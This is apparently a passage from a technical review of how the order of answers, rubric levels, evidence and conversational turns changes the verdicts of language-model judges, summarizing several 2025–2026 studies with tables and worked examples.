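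Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested eight newer judges on advertising. They took 258 user conversations, each with a chatbot's answer and a matching ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The judges compared these versions two at a time on six questions, including which reads more smoothly, makes the ad easier to notice or is better overall, and could call a tie. In half of the comparisons, a label marked the ad as sponsored. Swapping the order of the two versions changed 31.4% of verdicts on average. Grok-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the highest, at 44.1%. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell in between.

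Several differences could explain the gap between 6 points and 31%. The advertising study counts every change, including a change from a win to a tie, and doesn't subtract the repeat-run rate. Its pairs are also much closer, because both versions contain the same answer and ad. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order and had them write a short explanation that ended in a verdict, while the advertising judges gave each choice first and then a reason of under 15 words. Because all of this varied at once, along with the models, the low figures show only that some current judges handle order well on one kind of task, and those judges may do worse on closely matched answers.

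### Which slot a judge favors

Finding a judge's direction means separating its view of the answers from its preference for a slot. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, do this with a model in which position adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds:

- log-odds for X over Y when X comes first = 2θ + 2β
- log-odds for X over Y when X comes second = 2θ − 2β

Here θ measures how much the judge favors X for its content, and β measures how much it favors the first slot. Adding the two lines gives 4θ, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4β. A single order gives only the sum of θ and β, so a strong preference for X looks the same as a strong preference for the first slot.

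The judges in this study compared summaries of news articles at temperature zero and could call a tie. A negative β means a lean toward the second slot. The estimate was −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose range of uncertainty includes zero. The raw verdicts fit these estimates. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order on 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one.

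Ai and colleagues fitted a similar model to their judges' overall preferences, so both sets of estimates can be put on one scale. The table shows them as the chance that a judge picks the second of two equally good answers, given that it doesn't call a tie. An unbiased judge would be at 50%. Where there are two figures, the first is for labeled ads and the second for unlabeled ones.

| Judge | Material | Chance that the second slot wins |
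|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | News summaries | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | News summaries | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | News summaries | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ad placement | 70%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ad placement | 69%, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ad placement | 64%, 66% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ad placement | 64%, 63% |
| Grok-4.1 | Ad placement | 55%, 57% |
| Kimi K3 | Ad placement | 55%, 52% |
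| GPT-5.4 | Ad placement | 51%, 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Ad placement | 44%, 38% |

Most of these judges lean toward the second slot, whereas the usual finding in 2023 was a lean toward the first. Llama 4 Maverick is an exception and leans toward the first. GPT-5.4 shows almost no lean, yet swapping the versions changed its overall preference on 13% of labeled pairs and 23% of unlabeled ones. These changes could be due to chance or to leans that cancel out across pairs.

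The figures describe how a judge behaves with one prompt, because the slot it favors can depend on the prompt's layout, as it did when the summary study moved the article. This table gives the share of that study's pairs on which each judge chose the same slot twice.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Article last: first slot twice | Article last: second slot twice |
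|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. The exception came from GPT-4o-mini, which favored the second summary in both layouts. For GPT-OSS-120b, the difference was only one point when the article came last. Saying DeepSeek-V3.1 has a "primacy bias" would be wrong for half of these prompts, because it favored the second summary when the article came last.

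The quality of the options can also change which position a model favors. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models from 2024. The models chose paint colors for a child's room and candidates for a job, always from options of similar quality. All three favored whichever option came first when the options were among the best, and whichever came second when they were among the weakest. The level of quality at which the preference switched differed between models and between tasks.

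With three options, a judge can also favor the middle one. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle color every time in the second-weakest group. In the second-best group, Llama 3 8B split its choices equally between the first and last colors. Reversing a list of three leaves the middle option in place, so a test of a multiple-choice judge has to put every option in every position.

### What an "equal" option changes

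In the summary study, letting the judge call two answers equal, so that it didn't have to choose arbitrarily, reduced outright reversals in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight, mostly because judges called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other, as GPT-5-mini often did.

The "equal" option, a small change to the instructions, also changed verdicts when the judge rarely chose it. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini chose "equal" in only 0.5% of its verdicts, but it went from favoring the summary shown second to favoring the one shown first, whose share of the other verdicts rose from 37% to about 60%. Rerunning an identical prompt changed fewer than 3% of this judge's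 verdicts, so chance can't explain the reversal.

A tie option is still worth offering, because Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge would have called a tie. Suppose a judge picks X over Y in 60% of forced choices. It might prefer X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. Or it might find the two equal 90% of the time, prefer X 6% of the time and Y 4% of the time, and split the ties 60–40 when forced to choose. Both cases produce identical data. The same is true for any tie rate u below 100%, if the judge prefers X (1 − u) × 60% of the time and Y (1 − u) × 40% of the time, and splits the ties 60–40.

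A judge that is offered a tie may not choose it when it should. The advertising prompt told judges to choose "Tie" if they were uncertain or the difference was minor. On the question about overall preference, no judge chose it in more than 4.4% of its verdicts. But swapping the order of the versions changed 25% of the verdicts on that question for labeled ads and 33% for unlabeled ones.

### Score levels and criteria in a rubric

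Order may still matter when a judge grades one answer at a time, even though there is no second answer to swap. Judges often work from a rubric, which describes what each score means or lists the criteria to score. A judge that reads five descriptions, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", is also choosing from a list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list matters. They graded each text ten times with the score levels in different orders. Five of the orders were rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1), and five were rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so every score appeared twice in each place in the list. A judge that always gave a text the same score would choose each place exactly 20% of the time. The table gives the results for 1,600 gradings of news summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings.

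| Judge | Chose the first level listed | Chose the last level listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Rubrics usually list scores from lowest to highest. In that order, Gemma-3-27B's tendency to favor the last option should raise its scores, and GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to favor the first should lower them. Anyone who always uses this order would probably mistake position bias for a general preference for high or low scores. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for the text, a general preference for certain scores, and position in the list. The position term significantly improved the fit in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

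Writing the score levels as ordinary prose instead of a list made the bias about 21% stronger on average, so the list format isn't the cause. The bias also varied with the number of levels. For five of the six judges, it was smallest with three or five levels and larger with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, it roughly doubled when the rubric went from five levels to nine.

The same study separately tested the order of the criteria in a rubric. The judges scored stories on six criteria, including coherence and surprise, or summaries on four, and the researchers rotated the list of criteria while keeping the scoring scale fixed. A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between the positions with the highest and lowest average scores was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.80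 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. The judge writes the scores one after another, so when it scores the last criterion, its context includes its earlier scores as well as the prompt.

Even smaller shifts can change which of several answers ranks highest, a problem for evaluations that a later section covers. Because of these shifts, switching from pairwise comparison to single-answer grading also replaces one kind of order dependence with another.

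### Do flips happen only near ties?

If two answers are equally good and the judge has to choose, always picking the first does no harm. A high flip rate may therefore mostly mean that a test contains many close pairs. Yin and colleagues note that many earlier studies found order effects mainly among similar options. The advertising results also fit this explanation. Verdicts changed least when the judge was asked which ad is easier to notice, where placement makes an obvious difference, and most when it was asked which ad it would be more likely to click.

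Adding randomness can test the strict version of this objection, that flips occur only when the judge has no preference. At temperature zero, the three models in *Fragile Preferences* chose the same slot at least 98% of the time for every pair of colors, as if they had no preference. The researchers then repeated the comparisons at temperature 1, using both orders equally often. In eight of twelve cases, the model chose one color significantly more often than the other. In three of these, a model with no preference would produce such a result less than once in a million tries.

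Their worked example shows how the order of the options can hide a preference. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first option always wins, because the bonus is larger than the difference between the two values. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first option's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. B then wins 62.5% of the time overall, which reveals the model's preference for it.

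These results rule out the strict version for at least eight of the twelve cases. They are still consistent with a weaker version, in which flips happen when the difference is small. In the example, the difference is only 0.1. In one of the resume comparisons, the model's choices split 60–40 between the two candidates. The method measures which option the model prefers, which may not be the better one.

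How small the difference has to be for a verdict to flip depends on the judge. In the *BayesJudge* model at temperature zero, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would flip only on pairs where, without any position effect, it would give its preferred answer less than a 55% chance of winning. The limit is 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These limits are rough, because the model assumes that position has the same effect on every pair. But they show why it is little comfort that a strongly biased judge flips only below its limit, since nearly every pair falls below Claude Haiku 4.5's.

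A better test would use the judge's confidence in each verdict. This is easy to measure with typed decision models, which read a text and a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing anything. Most are language models trained further for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a component that produces probabilities. The typical language model judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much as a typed decision model.

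Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models in October 2026, with the same pairs and the same instruction to ignore the order, and found a clear position bias in all eight. The flip rate exceeded the repeat-run rate by 8 percentage points for Jev, the automated judge in *JEV versus LLMs*, and by 24 for Tev1 4B. Two of the eight models are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias as an ordinary judge. The study doesn't show whether the extra training, the format of the request or the missing explanation caused the bias to return.

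Flips were much more common among uncertain verdicts. When a model gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.6, 30% of verdicts flipped, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. After accounting for the test, the judge and the item, the odds of a flip fell by about half with each additional 0.1 of confidence. These figures combine the swap test with most of the study's other tests, which added irrelevant material such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. The relation for order alone could therefore be weaker or stronger, but this is the best evidence that flips are concentrated among uncertain verdicts.

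Even if swapping the answers shifted the probability equally on every pair, the verdict would change only where the margin was small, so verdict changes on close calls don't show that order matters only there. On roughly a fifth of the pairs, swapping the answers moved the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. The swap changed the verdict about as often. Counting only verdict changes misses the other shifts, which matter if the probability itself is used as a score.

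A judge's uncertainty also doesn't show that the answers are equally good. On the 439 pairs, Solar Decide was 90% confident on average but agreed with the dataset's label only 67% of the time. A judge this overconfident may also be wrong when it rates two answers as nearly equal.

The summary study offers another way to check whether flips are really ties. If they are, the pairs that flip should resemble the pairs that judges call equal. Pairs that a judge called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs where it named a winner both times. The difference in similarity between pairs that flipped and pairs that didn't was less than a third as large, so by this loose measure, ties differ from other pairs more than flips do.

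The results for separate criteria support this. When judges could call a tie and had first written an analysis of each summary, swapping the order typically changed their verdict on 4% of pairs for fluency and 43% for informativeness. For fluency, they mostly called a tie in both orders. Informativeness is harder to call a tie on, because two summaries of the same length can keep different facts. If a judge can't work out which facts matter more and picks the summary in the position it favors, it may pick the one that leaves out the main finding.

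## The order of the evidence

When a judge compares two answers, it chooses one of them, and a preference for the first or second position can decide which. A judge that reads ten reports on whether a drug is safe weighs them together to reach one verdict. Order can change how much weight each report gets, and the effect on the verdict then depends on the reports' findings.

Suppose a judge gives the first of two items 20% more weight than it deserves and the second 20% less. Item A should raise the log-odds of a claim by 2, and item B should lower them by 2. Starting from even odds, the judge ends at log-odds of 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 when A comes first, a probability of 69%. When B comes first, it ends at −0.8, or 31%. If both items should raise the log-odds by 2, the total would be 4 in either order, so swapping them would not reveal the bias. A judge can therefore look stable on one-sided evidence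 and still depend heavily on order when the evidence conflicts.

In all the tests below, the evidence is in a single prompt. Later sections cover evidence spread over several messages, and comparisons between models' guilt ratings and people's.

### Moving one item

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026) provides the cleanest test, moving one item through an otherwise fixed list of ten. Each list concerned a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The item that moved was a closely related experiment that supported the hypothesis. The test used 256 hypotheses from each of three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits.

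The results are in decibans, a unit of log-odds. A shift in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and one multiplies them by about 1.26, which takes a probability of 50% to 55.7%. The table gives each model's belief when the key item came first, minus its average belief when the item came fourth, seventh or tenth. A positive number means primacy. The last column shows what a belief of 50% would become after the same shift.

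| Model | Written reasoning | Advantage of first place (decibans) | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | No | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0 | No | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
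| Ibis0 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Ibis0 is Qwen3-30B-A3B with further training that rewards accurate probabilities. Its classifier version outputs a number without writing any text. That version made the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study but also had the largest primacy effect, so a model can forecast well and still be affected by the order of the evidence.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answered shifted the result toward later evidence, by 0.49 decibans for Qwen3 and 0.45 for Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero, so the support for this finding comes mostly from Ibis0. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only with reasoning, so the study does not show whether those models would display primacy without it.

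These shifts are all small, but the test was an easy one because nothing in the list opposed the key item. Each figure is also an average, so large shifts in opposite directions on individual hypotheses could cancel out and leave it near zero.

In a separate test of conflicting evidence, the study paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one. A consistent judge's response to the pair should equal the sum of its responses to each result alone. Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by 7.5 decibans on average, Claude Opus 5 by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3. However, the researchers averaged the two orders of each pair before calculating these figures, which removes the effect of order.

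Order can also matter when no items conflict. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models some measured points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict the rest. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, ended in the same state whatever order the points came in. The language models, which answered without written reasoning, could give different predictions and confidence when the order changed.

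### More passages, more spread

Ten or fifty passages have too many possible orders to test them all, so researchers sample some and measure how much the model's answer varies. Chlon, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, did this for 3,059 questions with two possible answers. Each question came with 3 to 60 short passages. For each order, q is the model's probability for one of the answers, and q̄ is the average of q over the sampled orders. The spread is the average distance between q and q̄. If q is 0.9 in half the orders and 0.5 in the other half, q̄ is 0.7 and the spread is 0.2.

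For both main models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the spread grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. Part of that growth probably comes from the shuffling method. The researchers cut each list into six bands and shuffled only within them, so passages couldn't move at all in a list of six or fewer, but could move up to nine places in a list of 60. When they checked GPT-4.1-mini with unrestricted shuffling, the growth was still logarithmic, but the slope was about 40% smaller.

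The paper's theory assumes that a model's log-odds are a weighted sum over passages, in which each passage's position contributes an amount ψ:

log-odds(q) = a + w₁ψ(position of passage 1) + … + wₙψ(position of passage n)

The weights w add up to 1. The theory assumes that moving from place r to place r + 1 changes ψ by at most C/r, so a move near the top of the list can change ψ more than one near the bottom. Since a small change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much, Chlon and colleagues show that the spread is at most about (C/4)(log n − 3/2) for large n. They take the logarithmic growth in their data as support for the theory.

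That limit is correct but much looser than necessary. In two random orders, a passage's two positions fall on opposite sides of the gap between r and r + 1 with probability 2r(n − r)/n². Multiplying this by C/r and summing over all the gaps gives C(n − 1)/n, which is below C. The assumptions therefore keep the spread below C/4 however many passages there are, and the spread should level off. If it keeps growing with the logarithm of n, either C rises as prompts get longer or something outside the theory affects the spread. The questions with many passages may also differ from those with few.

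Bigger models looked far steadier. In Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the spread in probability grew only slightly with the number of passages. But the spread in log-odds, which the researchers measured for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, still grew substantially. Confidence can hide an order effect because adding 1 to the log-odds (in natural logarithms) raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 99% only to 99.6%. A judge may therefore give stable verdicts on easy questions, where it is confident, but unstable verdicts on hard ones.

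### A rule for when to answer

In their plain-language summary of *Predictable Compression Failures*, the researchers describe their aim as teaching systems when not to guess. The rule they propose compares two quantities, both based on a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It works as follows.

1. Shuffle the evidence several times, and each time record the probability q that the model gives to the correct verdict.
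2. Average D(r, q) over the shuffles, where r is the probability of that verdict according to a trusted reference. When the reference is certain, r = 1 and each term is just −log q.
3. Compute D(t, q_low), where t is the target reliability, such as 0.95, and q_low is the lowest q from any shuffle.
4. Answer if the average in step 2 is at least as large as the figure in step 3. Otherwise abstain or look for more evidence.

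The rule needs the reference before it can decide anything. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the rule to cases where a database, a unit test or a carefully checked verifier can supply the reference. People usually use an AI judge because they have no such source.

More surprisingly, the formula as published can pass a model that is wrong in every order and stop one that is right in most of them. Suppose a model gives the correct verdict a probability of only 10% in every order. Step 2 gives 2.30 and step 3 gives 1.99, so under the rule the model answers. Now suppose it gives the correct verdict a probability of 80% in five orders and 10% in the sixth. Step 2 gives 0.57 and step 3 still gives 1.99, so the model abstains.

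In the paper's main trial, a specially trained version of Gemma 2 9B abstained on 24% of 528 questions. Its reported rate of unsupported answers was between 0 and 0.7%. By the ordinary measure of accuracy, only 80.5% of the answers it attempted were right, so the rate of unsupported answers is not an error rate.

A simpler use of shuffling needs no reference. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) asks the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes the majority verdict. The disagreement among the five verdicts also provides a baseline, since a more elaborate fact-checking procedure has to beat the variation that comes from reordering alone.

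### Two sides of a question

When two sources disagree, their order can change a model's answer. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six small open models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Swapping the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the page supporting the correct answer came first, by 11 percentage points on average.

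The gap was 19 points for Phi-4 but 2 for Qwen3.5-9B. Since every model changed at least 11% of its answers, most of Qwen3.5-9B's changes must have canceled out, with the first page gaining on some questions and the second on others. The changes weren't random, since the researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities and a rerun should give practically the same one.

A judge in a legal case has to weigh the evidence and also choose between two parties. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the human judges. An AI judge read the facts, the main legal question and an argument for each side. To test the effect of order, the researchers reversed the parties and their arguments together, using arguments by GPT-4o on one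 side and GPT-5.1 on the other. Across 20 model settings, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials.

Part of this comes from a judge's slot preference, here its steady lean toward one party. The lean is twice the gap between the first party's share of verdicts and 50%. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, chose the first party in 35.3% of its verdicts, a lean of 29.4 points toward the second. The winner changed in 35.4% of its trials, so the lean doesn't account for about 6 points of flips, which are split evenly between the two directions.

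The study didn't measure how often two identical runs disagree, so the leftover flips could be chance or order effects that differ from case to case. Its closest check left out the arguments and recorded how often each judge gave its usual answer to a case. Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order causes more variation than this check found in almost all settings, but two runs can disagree more often than the check suggests. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability c on every case, two runs disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). If it is certain on some cases and picks either answer with equal probability on the others, they disagree with probability 1 − c, where c is the average across cases. The last column of the table uses these two formulas as a rough range.

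| Judge | Winner changed | Steady lean (points) | Other flips (points) | Expected from reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 2.6, first party | 8.6 | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 1.8, first party | 15.4 | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 13.0, second party | 5.1 | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 13.8, first party | 10.3 | 12–21% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 25.9% | 19.0, second party | 6.9 | 6–11% |
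| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 29.4, second party | 6.0 | 12–21% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 19.0, second party | 18.9 | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 2.6, first party | 55.2 | 28–40% |

Ordinary variation between runs could explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips. It can't easily explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's, most of which go toward the second party. Magistral Small's total is also within the range for reruns, but its flips favor one direction too strongly to be chance, so order does affect it. GPT-5-nano, which had the 58% flip rate, shows almost no such lean. It behaves much like a judge that tosses a coin each time, which would flip on half of the trials. Its flip rate is above the rerun range, which might mean that order pushes it in different directions on different cases, or just that competing arguments make it more erratic than the bare facts do.

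Seven of the 20 settings had a statistically significant lean, five toward the second party and two toward the first. All the cases were hard by design, and easier cases would presumably produce fewer flips.

### Attachments that contradict the text

People often send a model an image or a recording with their own description of it, which is sometimes wrong. Several earlier studies found that models then rely too much on the text. But when the text comes last, models may favor it because of its position rather than because it is text.

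*Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two. The researchers paired each of 480 images and 480 speech recordings with a conflicting text that they wrote or selected. The prompt began with an instruction to answer from the attachment and ended with the question and two options. The attachment and the text came between these, in either order. The only other change was to the option labels, which the researchers swapped to cancel any preference for A or B.

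The experiment tested three vision models and three speech models, all small and open. With the attachment alone, they answered correctly 88% to 99% of the time. Adding conflicting text caused many answers to depart from the attachment in both orders. Putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that followed it in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. That share rose from 67% to 95% for Idefics3, a vision model, on one set of images, and from 6% to 31% for Qwen2-Audio on one set of recordings.

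Unrelated text produced much smaller changes, between −2.1 and +5.8 points, so the effect depends on the conflict, not just the rearrangement. Telling the vision models to trust the image whenever it disagreed with the text left at least 89% of the original effect.

This contradicts an earlier study, *Words or Vision*, in which putting the image last seemed to make answers follow the text more often. Li and colleagues first reproduced that result with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Moving the image to the end reduced the share of answers that followed it from 42.6% to 28.9%. But the earlier design had swapped the image with a block containing the task instructions, a warning about unreliable text, and the text itself, so moving the image last also put the instructions before it.

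To isolate this, Li and colleagues kept the wording of the instructions and the warning but always placed both before the evidence. Under the old layout, moving the image last had lowered the share of answers that followed it by 28.6 points. Under the new layout, the same change raised that share by 9.5 points on the same examples, so moving the instructions reversed the conclusion about order.

Another earlier benchmark, MCR-BENCH, always put the audio before the text, so it couldn't detect an order effect. When Li and colleagues moved the audio to the end, accuracy on its three tasks rose by 17, 15 and 51 points. The text's position therefore explains only part of the apparent trust in text. In their own layout, Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed the image only 33% of the time even when the image came last.

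### What decides between primacy and recency

Whether early or late evidence has more influence may depend on the kind of material. The health pages produced primacy, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also reports that early documents have extra influence when retrieved documents conflict. Mixed sources tend to produce recency. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of readings and a written summary that supported opposite forecasts. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last, and the gain was much larger when that source was the written summary than when it was the numbers.

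The pattern doesn't hold within the attachment study, though. When Li and colleagues removed the image and swapped the order of a correct text and a conflicting one, the effect of putting the correct text last ranged from −11 to +56 points. Two legal arguments are also texts of the same kind, and most of the significant order effects between them favored the second.

Knowing the model isn't enough to predict the direction either. In the legal study, with reasoning, Qwen3-8B leaned toward the first party and Qwen3-32B toward the second. Qwen3-8B also showed clear primacy on the health pages. But Carletti and colleagues included it in their tests, where nearly all the models depended on order and generally did better when the correct source came last.

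In the scientific study, written reasoning shifted influence toward later evidence and turned Ibis0's slight primacy into slight recency. Written reasoning can't be the main cause of recency elsewhere, because Carletti and colleagues found recency without it. The legal study compared more reasoning with less in ten cases. More reasoning went with a shift toward the second party in four, a shift toward the first in four, and no change in two. This is a weak test, since judges with little or no reasoning could still write an explanation before naming the winner on the last line.

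The evidence is strongest for layout. Moving the instructions reversed the direction of the order effect in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, even with the same images and descriptions. Moving the article similarly reversed which slot several judges of summaries favored. Wording can also matter, at least for the size of the effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 favored the first of two conflicting documents in all ten conditions, but small changes such as replacing "is" with "represents" made the strength of that preference vary about fivefold, from 0.7 to 3.8 decibans.

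Evidence may have more influence when it is closest to the question or the instructions, which would explain why the attachments did better just before the question. Nobody has tested this properly for evidence. Li and colleagues put filler between the image and the text, which strengthened the order effect in five of six combinations and weakened it in the sixth, but they didn't move the question by itself. A decisive experiment would move only the question, keeping the models and the conflicting evidence the same, and would include current frontier models with and without written reasoning.

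## The order of conversational turns

When material arrives over several messages, the model also reads its own earlier replies. A wrong guess in one of those replies stays in the prompt alongside the facts that contradict it.

A model can change its answer during a conversation because of the order of the information, the way the information is divided into pieces, or pressure from the user. These causes are easy to confuse, and each needs its own experiment.

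| Possible cause | What the experimenter changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The sequence of the user's messages | Their number and wording |
| Division | How many messages carry the information | The information and its sequence |
| Pressure | Whether the user disputes an answer | The information and everything before the dispute |

### One problem in two orders

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split a math problem into separate messages in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In the problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in five hours.

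Suppose the user's first message gives only the target and the 20 an hour. Two more messages follow, in either order. One mentions the melting, and the other says only "I don't think your answer is right."

| Order | Latest message | Justified answer | Unjustified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute, then melting | Opening | 3 hours | |
| | Dispute | 3 hours, perhaps with a question about what is missing | A new number, such as 4 hours |
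| | Melting | 5 hours | 3 hours, or 4.2 hours |
| Melting, then dispute | Opening | 3 hours | |
| | Melting | 5 hours | 3 hours, or 4.2 hours |
| | Dispute | 5 hours, after a check | Back to 3 hours |

The final answer should be five hours in both orders, because the melting justifies changing it from three hours to five wherever the user mentions it. The answer of 4.2 hours comes from adding time to the original three hours to replace the snowballs that melted. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, but this calculation leaves out the snowballs that melt during those 1.2 hours. Going back to three hours would be right only if the user withdrew the statement about melting, a kind of change that the next section covers.

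Moving the dispute also changes its meaning, because the user is disputing three hours in one order and five in the other. Someone who disputes "three hours" may well know about the melting, so it is sensible to ask what is missing. A fair test of order would have the user name the disputed answer. When the model can't check its answer by calculation, an objection from a knowledgeable user is evidence that may justify somewhat lower confidence.

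### Clarification before or after the ambiguity

In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (September 2026), Lin, Li and colleagues tested whether the point at which a user clarifies an ambiguous request matters. In their opening example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem on a failed rollout. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but still plays the failure down, as a board presentation might.

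The main dataset had 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. Each task had a full version, a version with the clarification first and a version with the ambiguity first, and all three contained equivalent information by the end. The table shows how often the final answer satisfied the clarified request.

| Model | Full | Clarification first | Ambiguity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
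| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Putting the ambiguity first lowered scores by 7 points for Pro and 10 for Flash. The gap between the full version and the clarification-first version was smaller, at 4 points for Pro and 7 for Flash, and gives a rough estimate of how much dividing the request across turns lowers scores. Pro met the request's explicit constraints about 74% of the time in all three versions, so ignoring stated requirements doesn't explain its extra failures.

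Lin and colleagues treat this as an initial sign that order matters, not as conclusive evidence for their explanation that the model commits to one reading too early. They warn that order effects can overlap with recency bias, and that traces of the wrong reading didn't increase consistently across the versions for every model. Simple recency bias would predict the opposite result, since the clarification comes last when the ambiguity comes first. But if the request comes last in the clarification-first version, the model may do better simply because it has just read it.

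The gaps are also uncertain. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't report how much results vary between repeat runs. If each figure comes from about 290 independent trials, a gap must be roughly 8 points to be statistically significant, so Flash's would be significant and Pro's would fall just short. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded all the answers, including its own.

A small follow-up test supports the idea that models patch their old answers. When the user's clarification came with an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and start again, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the grader found no traces of the old reading. But this test and the study's other follow-ups used only 200 trials in total. When the model was asked to keep a summary of the conversation, success rose from 43% to 49%, but traces of the wrong reading also increased. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries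 presented an open question as settled.

### Splitting a task across turns

Laban and colleagues measured the effect of splitting an instruction across several messages. They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving math problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. They cut each instruction into pieces. The first piece gave the goal, and each of the others added a detail. GPT-4o-mini usually simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per message and choosing whichever fit the conversation best. They tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

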